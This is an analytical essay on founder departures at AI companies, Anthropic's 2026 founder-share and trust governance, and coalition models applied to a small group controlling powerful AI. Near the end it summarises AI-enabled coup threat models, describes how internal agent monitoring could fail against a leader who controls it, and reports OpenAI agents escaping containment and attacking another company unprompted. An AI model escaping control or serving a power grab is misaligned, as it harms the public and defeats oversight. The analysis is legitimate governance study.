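Companies try to make leaving expensive by vesting shares, which means handing them over gradually, usually over four years. Someone granted $40 million in shares who quits after 18 months keeps $15 million and forfeits $25 million. A rival can cancel this penalty by adding $25 million to its offer, so vesting works best on people nobody else is bidding for. It is also more effective when the share price has risen sharply. If the shares have tripled in value since the grant, the forfeited part is worth $75 million, and a rival may be unwilling to pay that much for one researcher.

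Competition has weakened this tie. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered researchers stock that they can turn into cash within months. OpenAI used to make new employees wait a year before any of their shares vested, then cut the wait to six months. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the wait. This makes it easier to recruit people who fear losing all their shares if they leave or are dismissed early, but it also means employees forfeit less by leaving early.

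Tender offers have mixed effects on retention. An employee who can sell shares no longer has to join a public company to get cash, but also gains the savings to quit. OpenAI once used these sales to favour people who stayed. CNBC reported that it had let current staff sell up to $10 million of shares in a tender offer but limited former employees to $2 million, and that in June 2024, after former employees objected, it promised to treat both groups equally.

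By then OpenAI had already been forced to abandon a harsher practice. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret, or risk losing their vested shares, which were often worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign in April, told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

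Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said that the provision should never have existed, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested shares. Chief executives sign many documents, so he may not have noticed the provision, but staff still had reason to believe the threat. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

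In Hirschman's terms, the agreements made voice costly after exit. Dissatisfied employees could leave for a rival and keep every vested share, as long as they said nothing critical about OpenAI. Many former employees had a large sum at stake, so their silence before May 2024 is even weaker evidence of harmony than such silence usually is. The reversal came just after Leike publicly explained his resignation, and it removed one reason for others to keep quiet.

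### How much to read into a departure

When outside offers improve, more people leave, and each exit is usually weaker evidence of lost trust. As an invented example, suppose 20% of an AI company's senior researchers have lost faith in its leader. When outside offers are scarce, 30% of this disaffected group and 5% of their contented colleagues leave within a year, so someone who leaves has a 60% chance of being disaffected. If generous offers raise these rates to 50% and 25%, the chance falls to 33%. It falls whenever offers raise the contented group's leaving rate by a larger proportion than the disaffected group's, which is likely if few contented people would otherwise leave.

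The 25 founder departures at the six companies can be sorted in roughly the same way. Musk's, Sutskever's and Zoph's followed serious conflict. The seven at xAI in February and March 2026 probably reflect Musk's dissatisfaction, and Suleyman's followed complaints about his management. The other fourteen involved no known dispute. They include Weng's and Yang's, which followed illness, and several moves from OpenAI to other technology companies before 2019. So a little over half of the departures provide almost no evidence about mistrust among the founders, though not all of these were about money either.

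The count of fourteen is probably too high, because people often hide conflict when they leave, as Sutskever did. Money and mistrust can also both contribute to a departure, since a founder with mild doubts may put up with them for years until a good offer arrives. The count leaves out the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

High pay elsewhere can also hide mistrust. As Hirschman would expect, a founder who doubts the leader can leave for a better-paid job instead of arguing.

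## Anthropic's rules for keeping control among its founders

None of Anthropic's seven founders has left in almost six years, which makes Anthropic the main exception among these cases. In 2026 the company adopted rules on how the founders share control and what happens if they fall out.

Anthropic filed its public registration statement on 26 October, amended it on 2 November and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November. Trading began the next day, and the company completed the offering that month. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares and the founders sold more than 23 million of their own. The Tech Portal reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private sale to several technology companies. The founders sold about 1.4% of their combined holdings, worth about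 $1.9 billion.

The founders' special voting rights are new. The first draft of the filing had no founder share, according to a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Control rested with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. A later draft added the founders' share. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes and owned less of their company than other tech founders typically do. Their combined stake is about 10%, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so without special rights they could easily have lost a shareholder vote.

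### How the founders vote

The seven own a company called Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. This share has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. It carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock cannot reduce its voting power. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but can never have more than 49.9% of the votes in total. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

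Inside Founder LLC, each continuing founder has one vote, however many Anthropic shares they own, and a majority decides how to cast the whole 50.1%. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose this vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the vote.

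A founder who quits loses the vote but presumably keeps any shares already earned. The rule therefore gives founders a reason to stay that a rival's money cannot match, because no rival can offer a seventh of the control over Anthropic.

Removal for cause could matter most in a dispute. If the four grounds for losing a vote are the only ones, a founder whom Anthropic dismissed without cause would keep their vote. Whoever decides what counts as cause therefore has some power over the founders' majority.

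If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC must cast its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, so those shareholders decide the outcome. If they split 60 to 40, for example, Founder LLC adds 30.06 percentage points to one side and 20.04 to the other, and the total is also 60 to 40. Seven founders can fail to reach a majority only if someone abstains or there are more than two options. Deadlock becomes easier after one founder leaves, because six people can split evenly.

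Lichtenberg reports that Class F ends once the number of founders in Founder LLC, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. It has no fixed expiry date. An earlier draft that Reuters described in September counted "co-founders or their successors" towards the minimum. If the final rules also count successors, the share could outlast all seven founders.

### A four-to-three division

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the other three. If four founders wanted to replace the chief executive and the other three wanted to keep him, the four could direct all of Founder LLC's votes at the next election to three candidates who agree with them. Even if the other three founders and every public shareholder voted their own Class A shares against those candidates, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

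The chief executive would still have his job. If the board decides by simple majority, dismissing him takes four votes, so the three new directors would need at least one of the trust's directors to join them. The founders' votes protect him from the public shareholders, but the trust's four directors could dismiss him even if all seven founders objected.

If two founders leave, five remain, and three of them control the 50.1%. The table shows how these numbers change as more founders leave, if nobody replaces them. The third column applies if Dario and Daniela Amodei also both stay and vote together.

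| Founders remaining | Votes needed for a majority | Other founders the Amodeis would need | Result of an even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | Impossible unless someone abstains |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | At 3–3, Class A shareholders decide |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Impossible unless someone abstains |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | At 2–2, Class A shareholders decide |
| 3 | 2 | None | Impossible unless someone abstains |
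| 2 or fewer | Class F ends after 90 days | Not applicable | Not applicable |

After four departures, one family could control a majority of the general shareholder vote. The siblings might not agree, and the trust would still choose most of the board. But the minimum of three founders does not guarantee that three people share control, because when only three remain, any two can outvote the third.

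### The trust and the employees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. The trust holds the only Class T share, which has no expiry date and lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of the five trustee seats is empty. The current trustees are Clinton Health Access Initiative head Neil "Buddy" Shah, national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

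The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and can act only through the directors they choose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Anthropic made the same point after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

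That assurance was stronger then than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said at the time that the trust elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust now elects a majority, so trustees who had lost confidence in the chief executive could keep replacing directors until four were willing to dismiss him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was more cautious than Israel. She told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

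The founders might be able to reverse such a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and vote only on certain matters. If he is right, the trust's powers are presumably among those matters. In 2023 Anthropic described a different safeguard, under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

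OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. In a similar crisis, Anthropic's staff could side with the founders by voting, which would do far less damage than a mass resignation. But voting is easier than resigning, so the trustees could not count on winning a fight with a popular chief executive. They would probably need the support of either a majority of the founders or a large part of the staff.

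After Class F ended, the board would divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because an outsider needs more than one election to replace most of the directors. The trust would keep its majority, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the trust gaining control of Class T. Directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public purpose, though whoever elected them might not share that purpose.

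The founders' voting rules took effect only in November 2026, and no public dispute has tested them. Outsiders do not know whether the three founders on the losing side of a four-to-three vote would accept the result, or whether the trustees would use their power against the founders.

### Why the seven have stayed together

The founders stayed together for more than five years without the Class F share, so their shared history is a better explanation for their cohesion during that time. Some of them had known each other for years before 2021, and they had seen each other under pressure at OpenAI before they had a company to control.

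The split from OpenAI also selected for people who agreed with each other. A colleague who trusted Altman, or who did not want to work under Dario Amodei, could stay at OpenAI. Leaving OpenAI was not enough to keep a group together, since the founders of Thinking Machines had all left it too and most of them soon parted. But Anthropic's founders had also planned their exit together over a shared complaint.

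The founders' ownership is almost equal. Financial Express lists holdings from 241.4 million Class A shares for Daniela Amodei to 245.3 million for Dario, a difference of 1.6%. These figures include some stock options and promised shares, and Dario's total includes shares he can vote on other people's behalf, so actual ownership may differ slightly. In an August 2025 podcast interview, Dario said outsiders had predicted disaster for a company with seven founders and equal stakes.

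"The First Deal" (2011), the best-known research on equal splits, gives some support to the sceptics. Thomas Hellmann and Noam Wasserman studied 1,476 founders of 511 start-ups. Founders were less likely to divide the shares equally when they differed in how much money they put in, their experience of starting companies or their part in the original idea. In the first funding round, investors put a lower value on companies with equal splits. Hellmann and Wasserman attributed this mainly to the kind of team that chooses an equal split, not to the split itself. In their model, equal shares let founders avoid a difficult negotiation, and investors may reasonably wonder whether such a team will avoid other difficult conversations.

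Anthropic's founders had just negotiated a detailed separation from OpenAI, so they don't look like people who avoid hard bargaining. The study also measured valuations rather than how long founders stayed, so it can't show that equal shares hold a team together. But equal shares did remove one obvious grievance among Anthropic's seven founders, the kind that arose in 2017 when OpenAI's founders quarrelled over Musk's demand for more than half the equity.

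Family ties are a doubtful explanation for why the founders have stayed together. Wasserman and Marx found that social ties between founders were associated with more departures, and a brother and sister at the top could make the other five feel like outsiders. The founders are less equal at work than in Founder LLC. In November 2025 Observer listed Sam McCandlish as reporting directly to Daniela Amodei. He may vote as freely as anyone, but opposing a boss is harder than opposing an equal, which could help keep disagreements quiet.

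The founders have each pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes. This may make arguments about money somewhat less intense, because most of any gain would go to other people. But a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want a high share price, and each would keep about 49 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the offering price. Until they transfer the shares, the pledge is mainly evidence of their intentions.

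Commercial success has made staying pleasant. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $350 billion that November, and the offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Money alone is a weaker reason to stay than it appears, because a founder who left would have kept any earned shares and profited from the rise. The lock-up, which stops founders selling most of their remaining shares for up to a year, also gives them little reason to stay, since people who have left generally have to wait as well.

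The founders have spent little time under real strain. They all stayed after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and McCandlish stayed after stepping down as chief technology officer. Neither event is known to have set the founders against each other. A fall in revenue could strain them more, because Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The Tech Portal reports that it also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit in the second. If growth stalled, the founders would have to choose between cutting safety research, cutting computing power and raising money from people who might want more control in return.

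Shared history and the earlier split are the most convincing explanations, because both came before the company's success. Equal ownership probably helped, and luck may have too. Nobody can separate these influences with only one team to study.

### Control by seven people

Critics object that too few people control Anthropic and that nobody can remove them. Protos calls a group of seven "concerningly small" and points out that four are enough to direct the vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Anthropic also said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies.

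A columnist in NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* doubts that the seven founders will restrain each other at all. Former employees told the columnist that the company's shared view of existential risk was hard to contradict. If so, the danger is groupthink. If each founder independently judged a question correctly 70% of the time, a majority of the seven would be right about 87% of the time. If six of them followed the seventh, the group would be right only 70% of the time. The founders have stayed together, but that doesn't show whether they judge questions independently or follow one another.

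The trust attracts opposite criticisms. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its current trustees come mainly from health, security, economics and physics, whereas in December 2023 they included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, whose paper Fortune (2026) covered in June, criticize the whole idea of giving "mission guardians" power to override investors. Their paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board spent years in conflict with the company's owner, Unilever. That conflict is a warning against guardians using their power too freely, but Anthropic's trustees have not yet publicly used theirs against the founders.

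Public shareholders have very little say, but they knew this when they bought. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980 such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control, so the difference doesn't show that founder control improves performance. Shareholders also can't consent on behalf of people who own no shares but would be affected by Anthropic's decisions.

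Anthropic defends the rules by arguing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and need protection from market pressure. It cites decisions that lost it business, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image or video generators. These decisions are good evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up revenue, but the leaders made them without needing the Class F share, which did not yet exist. The argument for adding the share is that public shareholders may press harder for profit than the private investors did.

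Control is also more widely shared than at SpaceX, where Musk holds it alone. A majority of the seven founders can vote to restrain any one of them, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If Daniela Amodei sided with her brother, four of the remaining five founders would have to vote against them.

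## What the cases imply for a small group controlling far more powerful AI

If four of Anthropic's founders outvote the other three, the vote counts because courts, directors and shareholders accept the company's rules. A few people who controlled far more powerful AI might have nobody above them to enforce rules. Economists and political scientists have studied groups in a similar position, mainly military juntas and dictators' inner circles. Two of their models help explain why founders leave and why members of a group controlling such AI might not.

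### What a supporter gains by staying

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In the theory, *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate, the pool from which any leader can draw supporters. Suppose the leader divides resources *R* equally among the coalition, so that each member gets *R*/*W*. A member who helps a rival take over might not get a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival picks *W* people at random from the pool, the chance is *W*/*S*, and the expected share after defecting is

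(*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S*.

If *R* = 100 and *W* = 5, each member gets 20 now. Defecting is worth 10 on average if the pool has 10 people, and 0.1 if it has 1,000. Members should be loyal either way, but a large pool makes them far cheaper to keep. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded talk on the theory, describes leaders as paying their coalition just enough that joining a rival is no better. That costs a little over 50 in total with a pool of 10, but only about 0.5 with a pool of 1,000. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* likewise argues that supporters worry more about losing their places when the pool is large, so a leader can do less for them and still survive.

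This calculation leaves out founders' ability to quit without backing a rival leader. Suppose each of the five has an exit option worth 25. All five would leave, even with a pool of 1,000 people, because matching those options would take 125 and the leader has only 100 to share. If their exit options were worth nothing, the same five would stay for a little over 0.1 each.

Unlike an AI founder, someone who left a group that controlled decisive AI might find no comparable rival to join, and might fear prison or worse. The founders' average departure rate of 13% a year is therefore a poor guide to how often members of such a group would leave.

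A leader who understood this would prefer supporters with poor alternatives elsewhere. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, write that dictators commonly hire loyalists for jobs that require competence. AI companies have mostly been unable to hire this way, because the researchers they needed most also had the best outside offers.

The random draw in the model is unrealistic. A rival would probably want to reward the insiders who helped him, so defecting could be worth more than *R*/*S*. But they would have to trust him to reward them once he no longer needed them. Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) focuses on this problem of trusting a new leader. The calculation also covers only what members receive for themselves. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman thought their equity was good enough but still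 refused Musk's terms because of what he might do with AGI.

### When a majority can expel the rest

The economist Gordon Tullock thought plotting would gradually reduce a junta to "just one man", according to a conference paper by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin on whether juntas lead to personal rule. In their own model, from "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008), several people can keep power together.

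Each person in the model has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can permanently expel the rest, and the remaining members divide the resources in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup strong enough to expel the others would itself be stable afterwards.

Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold more than half the total of 12, so they can expel the third, and both would gain at first. The person with 3 gets 25% of the resources in the full group but would get 43% in a pair with the person with 4. That pair would not last, however, because 4 is more than half of 7, so the stronger partner could expel the weaker one and take everything. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join. The other two pairs fail for the same reason, and nobody has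 enough power to rule alone, so the three stay together even if they don't trust or like each other.

A change in one person's power can end this. If the person with 5 rose to 8, he would outweigh the other two, who have 7 combined, and could expel them both. If instead a fourth person joined with a power of 10, the original three would hold 12 of the 22, enough to expel the newcomer even though he would be by far the strongest of the four. AI that obeyed one member more than the others could therefore give that member sole control or give the others a reason to expel him first.

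The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose everyone has nearly equal power, but no two people have exactly the same amount. A group of three is stable, as before. In a group of four or five, three people are a majority, and in a group of six, the strongest three have slightly more than half the power. All these groups can therefore shrink to three. In a group of seven, a majority takes at least four people, and no group of four, five or six is stable, so the seven hold together. Continuing in this way gives stable sizes of 1, 3, 7 and 15, the sizes the 2008 paper reports for majority rule.

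When members have exactly equal power, the stable group sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A group of two is stable because neither member has more than half the power. A group of three is not, because any two can expel the third and remain as a stable pair. A group of four is stable because a majority requires three members, and a group of three would not last. The 2008 paper sets exact ties aside in its main results, but its rule gives these sizes if a majority must be more than half.

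The model applies to real founders only where a majority can expel the rest, which is rare. At xAI, no majority could dismiss Musk, who could dismiss anyone. At Anthropic, Founder LLC gives each of the seven founders one vote, but a majority has no general right to take a vote away. If it did, then under the model seven founders with exactly equal power could shrink to four, while seven with slightly unequal power would stay together. Nobody can measure the founders' power precisely enough to tell which case applies, so the fact that seven is one of the model's stable sizes is no evidence that Anthropic's founders will stay.

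OpenAI's board of November 2023 is a closer match. Its six directors had equal votes, and under the model four of them should expel the other two and then stay united. Four directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board, but Sutskever changed sides within three days. The model went wrong because it treats power as fixed and known, but staff and a business partner, who had no votes, held much of the real power.

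The model's more useful implication for a ruling group is that losing one member can endanger several others. If one of seven nearly equal rulers died, the strongest three of the remaining six could expel the other three. Members who understood this would have good reason to protect each other, even those they disliked.

### Replacing the people a leader needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could end leaders' dependence on other people. Past seizures of power have depended on soldiers and officials who carried out orders, and enough refusals could stop one. AI systems that did the same work would remove that obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about AI workers that are loyal to the head of an institution rather than to its rules, loyalties that someone hides in systems other people rely on, and a few people having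 exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

In selectorate theory, this would shrink *W*. If a leader with 100 to share needed two supporters instead of five, each of the two could get 50 instead of 20, but the other three would lose their places. A leader who needed nobody would have no reason to share anything. The leader could also choose supporters for loyalty alone, because AI would supply the ability. Members who see this coming have more bargaining power now than they will later, so they have reason to demand guarantees early or to act against the leader while they still can.

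The newest measures of automation come from AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without help. Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development in which its model Claude leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous in August.

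METR, the outside evaluator that examined OpenAI's July incident, also studied Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative.

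| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | As above |
| Anthropic: share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Claude did the rating |
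| METR: pace of capability progress at Anthropic | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Readers cannot check most of the key evidence |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at its 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation. The method is systematic, but a model could consistently overestimate or underestimate its own contribution.

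These figures don't measure the share of staff that a company could do without. Suppose a project has ten steps, each as hard as a two-to-four-hour task, and all ten must succeed. If the steps are independent, an agent with a 46% success rate per step would finish the project unaided about 0.04% of the time. At 90% per step it would finish 35% of the time, and at 99% it would finish 90% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the 0.04% figure is too low, but the example shows how a company could need its staff for a long time and then quickly stop needing them.

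Agents are also much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One specialist thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't confident that this would last.

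### Whether a staff revolt would still work

The employee letter of 2023 worked because OpenAI was worth little without the people who signed it. Figures from autumn 2026 suggest that a walkout by nearly everyone would probably still cripple the company, but a smaller one might not. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team that lost 40% of its people but kept its agents would do about as well as the full team without agents. It would still fall behind a rival that had kept both its people and its agents, so staff have more leverage when competition is close.

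Automation may concentrate this leverage in fewer people before it removes it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Thirty people could bring such a company close to a halt, and they could organise more easily than the hundreds who signed the letter. But a leader could also pay each of the thirty far more, or watch them more closely. This concentration may have begun at OpenAI, where the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October and the top tenth used at least $23,000.

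If AI agents had been able to keep OpenAI running in 2023, the directors could have accepted the resignations and kept Altman out. Automation would therefore strengthen whoever could give the agents orders and stop others from doing so. That could be a board, a founder or a small technical team, and not necessarily the chief executive.

People who quit would also take less with them. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, they took the knowledge of how to build large models, which was most of what a competitor needed besides money and chips. If a trained model did a company's most valuable research, it would stay on the company's computers when the staff left.

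Employees can object to misconduct or report it, and agents would have to take over that role too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. That may be a sensible way to catch faulty agents, but it would offer little protection against a leader who also controlled the monitoring.

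Agents might not obey the leader either. In July OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked another company, though no one at OpenAI had asked them to. A leader who used systems like these to replace staff who might quit would be relying on software that might ignore instructions. Davidson and his colleagues' argument depends on AI that is reliable enough to act for its owner in a crisis, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think such AI exists yet.

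Seizing power also takes more than research. The measures cover only computer work inside two companies, so they do not show whether AI could replace police officers, soldiers or the crews that keep power stations and data centres running. A group with very capable AI might persuade, pay or deceive those people instead, but it would still depend on them.

### What companies have that a ruling group might lack

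The founders' conflicts all took place under a government that none of them controlled. Musk could sue, Anthropic's founders could negotiate their exit through lawyers, and Sutskever could keep his stake after failing to remove Altman. People may quarrel more readily when they risk so little by losing, and they can settle more easily when a court will enforce the settlement.

Dictators' inner circles are closer to the imagined group in this respect. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. This shows that insiders are a serious danger to rulers even when they have no good way to leave, but not that inner circles usually break up, because the count leaves out leaders who died in office or left by constitutional means.

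The comparison with dictatorships is also imperfect, because dictators need armies, which can change sides, and a group with obedient AI might be safer from that danger than any past ruler. Founders are more like the imagined group in their skills, beliefs and control over technology, while dictators' allies are more like it in what they stand to lose. Neither comparison covers a group that needs no human help.

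### Conflicting conclusions

Knowing that their group is fragile gives insiders a reason to share power more widely, but overconfidence, to which successful founders may be prone, can outweigh it. Suppose each of seven members values sole control at 100, expulsion at 0, and a settlement with outsiders at 30. If all have an equal chance of ending up in sole control, fighting is worth about 14 to each, so all seven should prefer to settle. But a member who thinks he has a 50% chance of winning values the fight at 50, so he would rather fight.

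Myerson's work gives some theoretical support to this view. A leader who can't make credible promises may be better off accepting limits, because people will support him only if they can punish him for cheating. Those limits protect his supporters, though, and the public gains only if he needs its support too. OpenAI's founders wanted something similar in 2017 when they asked Musk for an ironclad agreement. He would not sign one, and they never looked for an outside party to guarantee it.

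The events of 2026 are more encouraging. Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Staff at rival companies had also signed the July letter on pacing AI development. MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) notes that news of an AI bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar came two days after the letter. The timing does not show that one caused the other, and Trump rejected new rules in September. There is also no evidence that fear of a split inside the companies drove any of these proposals, and fear of competitors and of the technology itself is the more obvious motive.

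The splits at xAI and OpenAI did not turn real power-sharing into formal one-person control. This counts against a darker view, following Tullock, that splits end with one person in control and so gain outsiders nothing. xAI looks like the clearest example of that outcome, but Musk was in control from the start. At OpenAI, a board kept formal authority after Musk left and again after 2023, even if Altman became harder to remove. However, the splits did remove people who were willing to say no, and a group without outside limits would have little else to restrain it.

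Splits can also spread power by creating competitors. Anthropic came directly out of a split at OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after losing his own fight there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a rating based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. Even at the widest gap, voters would prefer the higher-rated company's answer only about 53% of the time. Without these conflicts, the frontier might have had two leading American companies instead of four.

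This is good evidence that splits have spread AI capabilities so far. But Alibaba and DeepSeek ranked not far behind, and neither is known to have benefited from a split at OpenAI, so other competitors might have appeared anyway. The ranking also covers only released models, while a lead that mattered for control would more likely come from a model that a company kept for itself.

Faster AI progress could stop departing groups from building a competitive company. Anthropic's founders were working on their own chatbot within two years of leaving OpenAI. If a new company needs two years to reach today's frontier, and AI makes the leader twice as fast during those years, the leader will advance as far as it once did in four. The new company could also use AI to speed up its work, but only the systems that others were willing to sell. Splits are therefore more likely to give outsiders a choice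 of companies if they happen early, while the departing group can still catch up.

A group with no exit might either hold together or fight much harder. Suppose a member's current share is worth 20, sole control is worth 100, and a plot to take over has a 30% chance of success. For a founder with a fallback worth 15 if the plot fails, plotting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 15 = 40.5, which is more than the 20 from staying loyal. For someone who would be killed after a failed plot, which we can value at −100, plotting is worth −40, so loyalty is much better.

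The second person's calculation changes if he thinks others may expel and kill him first. If he puts the chance of that at 50%, waiting is worth −40 (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 100), the same as plotting. At any higher chance, plotting is better, even though it will probably fail. Such a group could look united for years, until each member suspected the others enough to prefer plotting to waiting.

This account best fits a small group controlling very powerful AI, because it does not assume that members can leave safely. It also reconciles the two models. Selectorate theory explains why members with nowhere else to go would stay quiet, and the coalition model shows how a shift in power could suddenly make some of them worth expelling. The founders' cases cannot confirm this account, since nobody in them faced losing more than a job, money or influence.

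### How little six companies can settle

Six founding teams are a small sample, and some people belonged to more than one of them. The teams are also famous, and journalists are more likely to report a founder's dramatic exit than a year in which nobody left.

Suppose groups like these are either fragile, with a 70% chance of a serious split in their first several years, or sturdy, with a 35% chance. A split is then twice as likely if groups are fragile, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. OpenAI, xAI and Thinking Machines all had a split or probably had one. Someone who began by considering both possibilities equally likely, and knew only about these three companies, would multiply the three ratios to get 8 and conclude that there is an 89% chance that groups are fragile.

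The founding teams of DeepMind, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have had no clear split. The probability that a team has no split is 0.30 if groups are fragile and 0.65 if they are not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.46 for each team. All six teams together give a ratio of about 0.8, and the probability that groups are fragile falls to 44%. The evidence for fragility looked strong only because the earlier calculation counted the three famous splits and left out the teams that had none.

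The estimate also changes a lot with small decisions about what to count. If complaints about Suleyman's management count as a split at DeepMind, the probability rises to 77%. If the sample instead includes Mistral and Cohere, which had kept all their founders at least into 2025, the probability drops to 14%. Even these figures imply too much certainty, because the calculation treats each team as independent although the companies share roots in OpenAI.

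Quiet companies may also have had splits that nobody reported. Including them in the list corrects for the extra attention that failures get, but it probably also means counting some hidden failures as successes.
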